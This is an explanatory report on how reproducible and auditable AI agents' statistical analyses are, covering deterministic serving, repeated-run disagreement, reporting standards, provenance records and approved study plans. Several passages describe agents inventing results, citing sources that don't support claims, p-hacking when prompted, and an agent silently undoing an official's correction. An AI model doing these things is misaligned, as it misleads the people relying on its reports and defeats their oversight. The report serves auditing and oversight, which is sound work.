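The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. In LLM-42's tests on the small Llama model, the server never had to recompute more than 11 per cent of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that it threw away 18 per cent with Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding error can send a token to a different sub-network, which would change the calculation much more than a wrong last digit does. Many large models now have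 this design, so LLM-42's results on a small conventional model may understate how much recomputation they need.

CoRun, the competing system, keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch of 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Most fast kernels give a request the same result in any place as long as the batch size stays the same. In one test with 32 requests, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy tokens waste computation when few people are using the server, so CoRun is better suited to a large overnight job than to one auditor's rerun.

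Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun's determinism on 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most 8 tokens of output. These outputs were very short, given that the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens before they diverged. Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that the answers must match. The proof is better support than the test, but it depends on whether they correctly identified which kernels behave the same in every place.

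Neither CoRun nor batch-invariant kernels help if the provider changes the number of GPUs. Servers often split a model across several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. Moving from four GPUs to eight changes the partial sums and therefore the rounding. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with four ways of splitting the model. On mathematics competition problems, ordinary kernels gave 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels still gave about 8 on average. Changing only the split moved the model's accuracy by over 4 per cent.

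They solve this by adding numbers in the pattern of a tournament bracket and using the same bracket however many GPUs share the work. All 12 configurations then gave identical output. The problem they identified is awkward for the city's auditor because a provider can move a model to different machines without changing the snapshot's name.

The lowest reported overhead is in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek's engineers wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One handles each text on a single core, and the other spreads a text across several cores when some would otherwise be idle. They call the remaining overhead "negligible" but give no measurement.

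| Method | What it keeps the same | Reported cost against ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | Order of addition at any batch size | 24–36% fewer tokens per second, according to Gond and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Shape of the calculation that checks the tokens | About 2% fewer tokens per second when 1 request in 11 needs determinism |
| CoRun | Size of the batch during writing | 68% longer per step in one test |
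| Tree-based kernels | Order of addition at any batch size and on any number of GPUs | 22–63% longer to respond |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Order of addition at any batch size | "Negligible", with no figure |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the teams used different models, machines and amounts of traffic. The higher overheads may also fall, since Thinking Machines Lab and Zhang et al. both describe their kernels as largely unoptimised. DeepSeek's claim is therefore at least plausible.

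### What customers of a hosted model can get

A city that buys access to a hosted model doesn't choose the kernels, the number of GPUs or the other requests in the batch. A seed setting, where the provider offers one, gives the city only partial control. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 guide to its seed setting among their sources for the point that answers can differ even when the seed is fixed. Temperature zero is also becoming harder to request as providers withdraw the temperature setting.

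In a 2025 study summarised by Zhao and colleagues, Atıl and colleagues found that every hosted model they tested gave varying output under settings that should have been deterministic. On some tasks, the gap between the best and worst scores obtainable from repeated runs reached 70 per cent. Providers have since replaced many models from that period, but better models don't remove the cause of this variation while servers still process requests in changing batches. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues judged that people used deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification rather than for real customers.

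The city should therefore assume that a hosted model is nondeterministic unless the provider promises otherwise. It should read the terms of any such promise closely, because a promise of "deterministic output" that doesn't name its conditions guarantees very little. Even an honest guarantee can be narrow. CoRun's applies only to the same prompt and seed, and only while the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division across GPUs all stay the same.

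A few identical answers are weak evidence of determinism. Of the 1,000 Feynman answers, 8 had the rarer of two tokens at position 103. If separate requests vary independently, someone who sent the prompt ten times would have a 92 per cent chance of never seeing that token there.

The city would have more control if it ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, using the deterministic mode in SGLang or vLLM. It would then have to record the type and number of GPUs and the version of the serving software along with the rest of the configuration.

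### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Developers of these methods often present determinism as a foundation of reproducible science. This is sound for a single call to a model, because the same input produces the same text when the weights, software and hardware are the same.

An agent's run is harder to repeat than a single call because it may contain hundreds of calls. If each call had a 1 per cent chance of coming out differently, a run of 100 calls would differ in at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. Deterministic serving would remove that variation but not changes in the model's input. If a web search returns a new page, or the surrounding program inserts today's date into the prompt, the model may well give a new answer.

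When the inputs do match, determinism lets an auditor run cleaner experiments. She can add one sentence to the city's instructions, telling the agent to keep people without an address, and run the analysis again. If the estimate moves from 0.4 to 1.1, she knows the sentence caused the change, not other people's traffic.

Even a deterministic agent can give a different answer when the question is reworded. The city could ask "Did the programme raise employment?" or "What effect did the programme have on employment?" The agent might drop the 600 people every time it gets the first question and keep them every time it gets the second. The results of 0.4 and 1.1 would both be repeatable, and a city that tried only one wording would not learn that its answer depended on the wording.

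A deterministic answer can still be wrong, and greedy sampling can hide how close the agent came to a different one. If "drop" has a probability of 51 per cent and "keep" has 49, a few fresh runs with ordinary sampling would probably show the auditor that the agent could give either answer. At temperature zero on deterministic software, she would see "drop" every time, just as she would if the probabilities were 99 and 1.

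She can make runs repeatable without hiding this variation by leaving the temperature above zero and recording a different seed for each run. CoRun and the tree-based kernels both support this kind of sampling. Twenty such runs would each be repeatable under the same conditions, and together they would give her a rough idea of how often the agent keeps the 600 people. How much repeated analyses disagree in practice is a larger subject, because analysts can reasonably make different choices with the same data.

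### A regulator's test: Annex 22

Medicines regulators have considered making identical output a condition for using AI. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency consulted on a new annex to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how companies make medicines. The draft appears in *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates.

The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only static models, which don't keep learning during use, and requires them to give identical outputs for identical inputs. On this basis it excludes generative AI and large language models, which companies "should not" use in critical applications. Companies may use these models in other applications, but qualified staff must always take responsibility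 for checking that the output is suitable. For instance, a company could presumably have a language model draft training material, but not decide whether a batch of tablets is safe to sell.

This reasoning has a weakness. A language model with frozen weights, running on batch-invariant kernels and unchanging hardware, would be static and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It would pass both technical tests, yet the draft would still exclude it by name.

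The drafters may not have had such systems in mind, since the consultation and the Thinking Machines experiment date from the same year. But other parts of the draft address risks that determinism does not remove, such as a model giving the same wrong answer every time. Before using a model, a company must test it on representative data, including rare cases, and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. During testing, the company must record which features of the data contributed to each decision. It must also consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. After any change to the model or the system around it, the company must assess whether to test it again.

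The exclusion may not remain in the final annex. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency was still considering how to act on them. EMA asked the invited experts how the annex could accommodate models with probabilistic output, how reliably technical guardrails can catch fabricated data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells AI training to drug companies, still treated the text as a consultation draft when the firm updated it on 19 October.

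## How much repeated analyses disagree, and how to report it

Two runs of the same agent can differ in wording and still give the city the same answer. In 2026, several research teams had language models analyse the same data dozens or thousands of times to measure how often the conclusions differed.

### How defensible choices change a conclusion

To answer the question "Did the programme raise employment?", the agent has to decide whether to keep people without a current address, whether four hours of work a week counts as employment, whether to measure employment six or twelve months after the training, and whether to adjust for previous earnings. With two reasonable options for each choice, there are 16 possible analyses. Ten such choices would make 1,024. A statistician could defend many of these analyses, but the city's report contains only one.

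The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths. An analyst can go wrong this way without cheating. For example, one who expects the programme to have failed may accept a low first estimate but look for mistakes if the first estimate is high.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded agents doing something similar. They gave agents survey data, asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state, and wrote either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief into each agent's instructions. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran almost the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly lower support. They then responded differently, though both responses are normal practice. The anti-immigration agent treated the result as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent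 attributed it to other differences between countries and added adjustments that compare each country with itself over time.

### The same instructions, different estimates

Estimates can also differ when nobody suggests an answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested this with twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote code to combine the yearly files, find people reappointed to the same post, calculate reappointment rates, regress those rates on the number of appointments, and draw a chart. Each model made ten attempts at each combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

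Some attempts found that reappointment rates rose with the number of appointments, and others found that they fell. The size of the estimate varied too. Setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee the same result each time.

Rounding differences on a busy server can make a model write different code even at temperature zero, and the estimates varied mostly because that code prepared the data differently. The attempts sorted records differently, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. Some kept records with no organisation name and others dropped them. Cui and Alexander left these details open because they wrote the instructions the way a manager might brief a junior analyst. The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the models repeatedly used a few common approaches.

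Most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so despite the change of sign, a careful reader would usually have concluded that there was no clear relationship. Only a few attempts would have led to a different conclusion, and all of them came from the prompts that gave the whole task at once. The test covers a single task, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect its output might catch some of these problems, but it also has more chances to make a different choice.

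### Telling the agent what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested agents that could run their code and revise it. The agents used three datasets, one for each question, to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. Bertran and colleagues specified which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they were measuring different things.

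They used four models and five versions of the instructions. One version described the hypothesis as implausible, one was neutral, and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice. The fifth and strongest encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result).

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that ran the analyses, then audited the full transcript of every run under separate instructions. It rejected runs with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or no report of uncertainty, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 (67 per cent). Even among the runs that passed, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive.

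The instructions had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest version than under the "implausible" one, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether these gaps include the runs that failed the audit. This matters because the auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the two versions that asked for support, compared with about a fifth under the others. They report that removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

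Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. On this evidence, an official who tells the agent "we suspect the programme isn't working" does less damage than one who asks it to find evidence that the programme isn't working.

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief could matter much more. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The two studies may differ because of how much searching the agents did. Each agent in Miao and colleagues' study had to fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap widened in later rounds and again when the agents chose what to report. An auditor who reads the city's trace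 should therefore count how many regressions the agent ran before it settled on 0.4, and check the results of the others.

### Choices that a fixed checklist misses

To find out why runs disagree, an auditor could list the usual choices, such as exclusions, variables and type of model, and note what each run did. Bertran and colleagues did this for the referee data, using 21 categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from one set of 207 runs fitted none of these categories.

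ForkSCOPE, the tool they built, draws up the list from the analyses themselves. A language model marks the lines of code that make each analytical decision and links them to any sentence in the report that describes it. It then groups decisions that do the same thing in different words. Two decisions belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not make both in the same script. Keeping the 600 people or dropping them would be a fork, but dropping them and adjusting for age would not, because one script could do both.

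Balaji and colleagues ran the tool on 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by human teams, and it found 317 forks. Bertran and colleagues' codebook had no counterpart for 60 per cent of the most heavily used decision points. Most forks came up too rarely to matter much, and only 17 were both common and contested.

The choices most closely associated with whether an agent found bias included how it calculated the uncertainty of its estimate and what it did with players who had no skin-tone rating. The second choice, like the handling of the city's missing addresses, looks like routine data cleaning but may decide the answer. The association doesn't prove that these choices caused the verdicts, because agents make many choices together and nobody assigned them at random. When Balaji and colleagues tested the prediction on held-back runs, the choices together predicted less than a third of the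 variation in verdicts.

Reading the reports would not have been enough to find these choices. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64 per cent of the agents' decisions and about 53 per cent of the human teams' decisions from the reports alone. About 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the reports.

These figures are rough because ForkSCOPE relies on language models, so its own results vary between runs, like those of the analyses it is meant to study. Repeated builds from identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, and using a different model to read the analyses roughly doubled the measured rate of unmentioned decisions. The common forks were much more stable. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same.

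### A score for consistency

An auditor who has made ten fresh runs may want a single number for how well they agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose one for tasks that an agent either passes or fails:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. The score for one task is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. Dividing this by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

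The city can't use the score in this form because nobody knows the right answer and so nobody can count successes. The auditor can adapt it by letting *p* stand for the share of runs that reach a particular conclusion. If 7 of 10 fresh runs find no clear effect, *p* is 0.7 and the score is (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues did not test this use of their formula.

| Runs out of 10 that find no clear effect | Score |
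|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

A score as low as 0.16 is reasonable for a 70 per cent majority, because a fair coin tossed ten times splits 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Scores also tend to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that chose its conclusion by tossing a coin should score 0, but its average score would be 0.1 with ten runs and 0.2 with five.

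A high score isn't evidence that the agent is right. If an agent fails a task every time, *p* is 0 and the score is (0 − 1)², which is 1. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, so ten estimates between 0.3 and 0.5 get the same score as ten between −2 and 0.5 if all of them count as "no clear effect".

Rabanser and colleagues calculated the original score for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks. It attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed when repeating a task they had already completed. The newest models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because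 a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

Neither set of tasks consists of statistical analysis, and each model ran in only one surrounding program per set. Still, the results give the city little reason to assume that a more capable model would make its answer more repeatable. An early preprint gave the wrong formula for the score, so anyone reusing the score needs the formula from the published version.

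### Whether human analysts disagree as much

Much of this also applies to people. The referee dataset comes from a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and question. Bertran and colleagues recount that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for lighter-skinned players.

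Researchers might have picked that dataset because it was contentious. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) therefore sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 new analyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the original results.

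Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared people and agents on the referee question. Three data scientists read the 29 teams' reports and scored each conclusion from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes), and an agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex scored its own conclusions on the same scale. On this scale, 76 per cent of the human analyses and 86 per cent of the agent's counted as "yes". The human scores were spread fairly evenly, whereas the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

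The agent's repeated analyses of that dataset disagreed with each other somewhat less than the teams' analyses did, even though Rewolinski and colleagues had deliberately varied the agent's input, for instance by adding irrelevant columns or opening the question with a strong opinion. But this comparison covers only one agent and one famous dataset, which may well have been in the model's training data.

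People and agents also seem to disagree over similar choices. *Nonstandard Errors*, a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, had many teams of finance researchers test the same hypotheses on the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeats that design with agents, whose results also varied, largely because of choices that human researchers make in practice. The results still varied after AI reviewers pushed the agents towards the best paper. Where the agents converged, they seemed to be imitating examples rather than responding to an evaluation.

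The objection is therefore right about the amount of disagreement. A city that hires one statistician also gets one of many possible answers, and usually never finds out what the others were. But an agent can repeat an analysis thirty times in an afternoon, whereas a statistician would need weeks and would remember her earlier attempts.

### What cheap reruns make possible

Each analysis by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Suppose each run of the agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding a clear effect, and the training provider wants a report that finds one. If the provider runs the agent three times, it has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one such result. Ten runs raise the chance to 97 per cent, for about $17. The provider can then publish the run it prefers without mentioning the other nine, and the saved code will reproduce the published result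 exactly.

A reviewer who sees only that report would probably not object. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check 160 analyses for major methodological errors, and 137 passed. They also gave 40 of the analyses to three human reviewers each, all with doctoral-level statistical training, and a majority passed 31. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication. They weren't necessarily careless, since most of these analyses were probably acceptable individually, but they had no way to see what else the agent had tried.

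Selective reporting can produce a finding even when the data contain no real relationship. Miao and colleagues scrambled the immigration data to remove any such relationship, and agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing results, although the gap was less than half as large as with the original data.

The low price also helps the auditor. Rewolinski and colleagues ran their agent 100 times on each of 11 datasets, and another 100 times on a version of each with every column shuffled, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They tested whether the average answer was "yes" and whether the answers differed clearly from those for the shuffled data. Only five of the 11 datasets passed both tests, but a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11.

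One of the six was about pupil-teacher ratios in schools. The agent's average answer was a weak yes (56 out of 100), but its answers overlapped too much with the ones it gave for shuffled data. The city's auditor could run the same test by shuffling the columns of the 8,000 records and asking the agent whether the programme worked. If the agent often finds an effect in the shuffled records, a similar finding from the real ones is weak evidence that the programme worked.

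Asking the agent how sure it is works poorly as a quicker alternative to rerunning the analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each analysis and predict how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its predictions and the actual reruns was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. On shuffled data it fell to 0.18.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, the probability that another analysis of the same data, addressing the same question, would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents carry out many plausible analyses and log every one. If 6 out of 200 such analyses gave the city an estimate at least as extreme as the published one, the m-value would be 0.03. In the study of human teams and immigration, 13.5 per cent of the published analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent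 of plausible analyses.

A low m-value gives the auditor a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone cherry-picked, because an unusual analysis is sometimes the best one. The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison. Bertran and colleagues showed that the model and the instructions both shift the range of results, and warn that agents may share blind spots. Someone who wanted a high m-value could choose agents that tend to agree with them.

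Reruns can also show how much of the disagreement comes from a vague question. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. The city could likewise narrow its range by telling the agent in advance what to do about missing addresses, though this wouldn't make the instruction correct.

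### What a report should state

If a city reports only 0.4, readers cannot tell whether another run would give the same result. It would be more informative to treat reproducibility as a distribution and report how many repeated runs came within a stated distance of the published figure.

The report should first state the number of runs. Even large projects sometimes do only one. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which examines how published finance results hold up under alternative choices, ran each paper once and notes that its results might change if different agents repeated the work. In Rewolinski and colleagues' tests, five runs were enough to classify most datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. If the runs are independent, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true share from about 35 to 93 per cent, while 70 out of 100 narrows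 the range to about 60 to 79 per cent. At Miao and colleagues' prices, 100 runs would cost about $170. Cui and Alexander also recommend using models from at least two companies.

The report should list the individual estimates or plot them, because an average can hide clusters. Suppose the city's ten runs give 0.3 twice, 0.4 four times, 0.5 once, 1.0 once and 1.1 twice. The average is 0.59, which no run produced. The list shows two groups, so an auditor can look for the choice that separates them.

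A report should list discarded runs and the reason for discarding each one. Some exclusions are sensible, such as dropping a run that reported numbers its code never produced. Others depend on judgement, and a deployer that makes them after seeing the estimates can influence the result. Bertran and colleagues dealt with this by reporting results with and without the runs that failed their audit. The report should also include runs that crashed. In Cui and Alexander's test, Gemini Flash 3 never completed the task when it received the steps one at a time, and a count of only the finished analyses would have left this out.

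Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts, as they do code and data. The city should publish every version of the prompt it tried. If an official first asked a neutral question and later asked for evidence that the programme had failed, a reader needs to see both prompts and know which one produced each run.

Finally, the city has to decide before the runs how close results must be to count as the same. Aczel and colleagues registered their tolerance in advance, at 0.05 in Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size. Within that tolerance, 34 per cent of the new analyses matched the original result. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57 per cent of the same analyses would have matched. A city that chose its tolerance after the runs could make it wide enough to call almost any set of them reproducible.

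*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft about agents at banks and similar firms, also recommends setting the number of runs and the minimum acceptable results in the test plan before testing starts. It keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure.

The tolerance should depend on the decision. If the city would keep funding the programme for a rise of 0.8 points or more, then 0.3 and 0.5 are the same answer for its purposes, and 0.5 and 1.1 are not. It could set a tolerance of 0.2 points and write it into an approved plan that it can't quietly revise later. With two further runs that it had to discard, its report might then say:

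> We planned 12 runs with the same model snapshot and the prompt in the appendix. One crashed, and we excluded another because it reported a figure its code had not produced. The other ten gave estimates from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. Before the first run, we set a tolerance of 0.2 points around the published estimate of 0.4, and seven of the ten estimates fell within it. The other three, which were 1.0 or 1.1, came from runs that kept the 600 people without a current address.

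## Tracing each claim to its evidence and to the approved plan

In its sample report, the city attributes its three highest estimates to runs that kept the 600 people without a current address. A reader can confirm this only by tracing each estimate back to the code that selected the records. Agent software already logs much of what happens in a run, but an ordinary log doesn't link a sentence in the report to the data behind it or show whether anyone approved the agent's choices.

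### What an ordinary trace contains

Most tracing software records a run as a tree of spans. Each span records one operation, such as calling the model or running a script, with its start and end times and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from Argonne National Laboratory, illustrates this with a research workflow lasting 6 hours and 12 minutes. Below the workflow are stages such as coding (1 hour 42 minutes) and writing (28 minutes), then model calls of a few seconds each, and finally a note that reads "814 more runtime events, all faithfully recorded".

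Suppose the auditor has a trace like this for the city's run and wants to know what supports the sentence about 0.4 percentage points. She can search for "0.4", but if the agent tried thirty regressions, several of the estimates may round to that number. Once she has found the right regression, she still has to work out which version of the cleaned file it used. The line of code that dropped the 600 people may be in a script that ran two hours earlier. Everything she needs may be in the trace, but no entry corresponds to the sentence she is checking.

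The trace may also lack the content of the calls. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes standard field names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the number of tokens. A mismatch between the two model names could alert an auditor when a provider reroutes requests, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But under the companion *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer opts in. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, the auditor might learn that the agent ran Python for 7.4 seconds but not see the code.

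OpenTelemetry's reasons are sound, since this material is bulky and often sensitive. For production systems it recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. A city that wants reviewable analyses has to set this up before the first run. The conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post by Boyu Wang (2026) on a software vendor's blog, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

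### Recording where a result came from

Provenance is the recorded derivation of a file, number or sentence from earlier ones. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance, *PROV-DM*, in 2013. *PROV-DM* describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities include files, tables and reports. Activities take place over time and use or produce entities. Agents bear some responsibility for what happens and can be people, organisations or software, so the city, its official and its AI agent would all count. Relations have past-tense names, such as "used" and "wasDerivedFrom", because they describe what happened.

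W3C warns against inferring derivation from these links alone. A script may load the city's case notes and then ignore them, so it used the notes but its output does not derive from them. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides whether one thing derives from another. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the model to AI agents that steer scientific workflows, which earlier extensions did not cover.

Derivation is also different from support. If the agent wrote "no clear effect" by revising an earlier draft, the sentence derives from the draft, but the draft isn't evidence about the training. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines nine relations for describing an agent's run. PROV has equivalents for seven of them, though they are often weaker. It has none for "support" and "contradict", because those depend on comparing the content of two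 records, and PROV covers how people and software produced the records.

### A separate record for each claim

Yin and colleagues propose giving every important claim its own record, containing the text of the claim and a pointer to the evidence. The record can also specify which field the agent read, which value it took and what comparison it made. A checker, which may be a script, a model or a person, adds a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". In one of their examples, a draft reports a score of 87.4 where the results table has 84.7, and the checker records a failure with both numbers. If someone later corrects the claim, the old version and its verdict stay in the log.

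For the job-training analysis, the chain might look like this:

| Record | Contents | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| File A | The city's 8,000 original records, with a checksum | Starting point |
| Exclusion step | Script version, the rule "no current address", input file A, output files B (7,400 people) and C (600 people) | Derivation |
| Regression step | Script version, input file B, output table D | Derivation |
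| Claim | "The training raised employment by 0.4 percentage points" | The statement under review |
| Evidence link | Table D, row "training", value 0.4 | Evidential support |
| Check | Checker's name and version, verdict "supported" | Evaluation |
| Approval | An official approved the final report; no entry for the exclusion step | Human intervention |

Yin and colleagues call files and claims "individuals", steps "operators", verdicts "fitness records" and human instructions "steering commands". The records can accompany an ordinary trace, and each step can link to the spans that show how the software carried it out.

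An auditor with these records could run queries such as:

- Which claims in the final report have no evidence or failed their check? None.
- Where does 0.4 come from? Table D, which the regression produced from file B.
- Who was in the original data but not in the regression? The 600 people in file C.
- Who decided to leave them out? The agent. No human instruction is attached to that step.
- What else did the agent try? Twenty-nine other regressions, two of which kept the 600 people and gave 1.1.

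The last query works only if the software records rejected results as well as accepted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest using queries like these as an acceptance test for the software, since a system can log every prompt and tool call and still be unable to answer them. They report no test of whether reviewers work faster with such records, but suggest measuring how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without the records, using the best existing logs for comparison.

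### A correct link can support a misleading result

Yin and colleagues keep derivation, evidence, evaluation and human intervention separate, although a single "depends on" link would be simpler, because one can be sound when another isn't. In the city's chain, the claim passed its check because the 0.4 in the sentence matches the 0.4 in table D, but the checker didn't look at file C. The words "no clear effect" also need their own claim record, linked to the uncertainty of the estimate, because a small estimate alone doesn't show that the effect is unclear.

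An instruction can also fail to affect the result. Suppose an official told the agent halfway through to keep everyone, and a later cleaning script dropped the 600 again. A reviewer who read only the log of human instructions would probably think she had dealt with the problem. The reviewer could see that the agent had undone her correction only by checking how file B was derived.

Wang and colleagues add that something can influence an analysis without justifying it. If the agent read a web page calling the training programme a failure and then stopped searching after its first low estimate, the page would have influenced the result without being evidence that the training had no effect.

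Some links are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the surrounding software logs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares itself. The software can log that a script opened file B, but whether table D supports a sentence is always a judgement. An agent's own citation is the weakest basis for that judgement, because agents sometimes cite sources that do not support the claim. The agent's stated reason for dropping the 600 people is also only a declaration, even if the agent wrote it down before running the script.

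Several systems add stricter checks. *ScientistOne* (2026) requires every numerical claim to trace back to a recorded output, such as an execution log, and the city's 0.4 would pass. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) sets out three levels of checking for research packages: whether the files and links are complete, whether an AI reviewer finds the argument sound, and whether the main claims reproduce when somebody runs the code. A claim in those packages could name its evidence without any test of whether the evidence was good enough, so *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds a test that a computer can run. For the city, the test could read table D and require the estimate to equal 0.4 after rounding.

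*ProCARE* (2026), a system for automating real-world studies, also restricts the wording of claims. A claim enters the report only if it passes both a trace check and a policy check:

Admit(*q*) = 1 if Trace(*q*) = 1 and Policy(*q*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The policy check tests whether the study design can support that kind of claim. A descriptive analysis may support a claim that two things go together, but it may support a causal claim, such as "raised employment", only if the study meets further conditions. If the city couldn't defend its comparison between people who took the training and people who did not, the report would have to use a weaker sentence, for example that employment was 0.4 percentage points higher among those who took it. That would be an improvement, but it would still leave out the 600 people.

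### What the agent was allowed to do

Once the auditor has found the 600, she needs to know whether the agent was allowed to remove them. Even a perfect record of the run can't show this, because permission comes from a decision made outside the run. PROV can represent such a decision as a plan, meaning the steps somebody intended to follow, and an activity can refer to that plan. W3C notes that a reviewer can compare the plan with what happened, but PROV doesn't require a plan or specify what one should contain.

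In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose a "study contract" that a person approves before the agent starts. It covers the question, the permitted scope of claims, the data, the groups to compare, the measures and decision rules, the planned runs, the evidence the study must produce, who approved what, and which changes the agent may make during the study. The agent can read the contract and suggest changes to it, but cannot approve them. Software stores a checksum of the approved version, so any later edit cancels the approval. Waiving a requirement or releasing the final report also requires approval from a person whose identity the system has confirmed outside the chat with the agent.

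To decide whether a claim is admissible, a reviewer needs the approved plan as well as the package. Suppose the city's package contains the data, code, trace and report, but no analysis of payroll records to find out what happened to the 600 people. If the approved plan required that analysis before anyone could report an effect, the claim is inadmissible. If the plan made the analysis optional, the claim is admissible. The package is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the package can't tell them apart. If she follows a fixed rule, she must give the same answer in both cases, and if she answers partly at random, the probability of each answer is the same in both.

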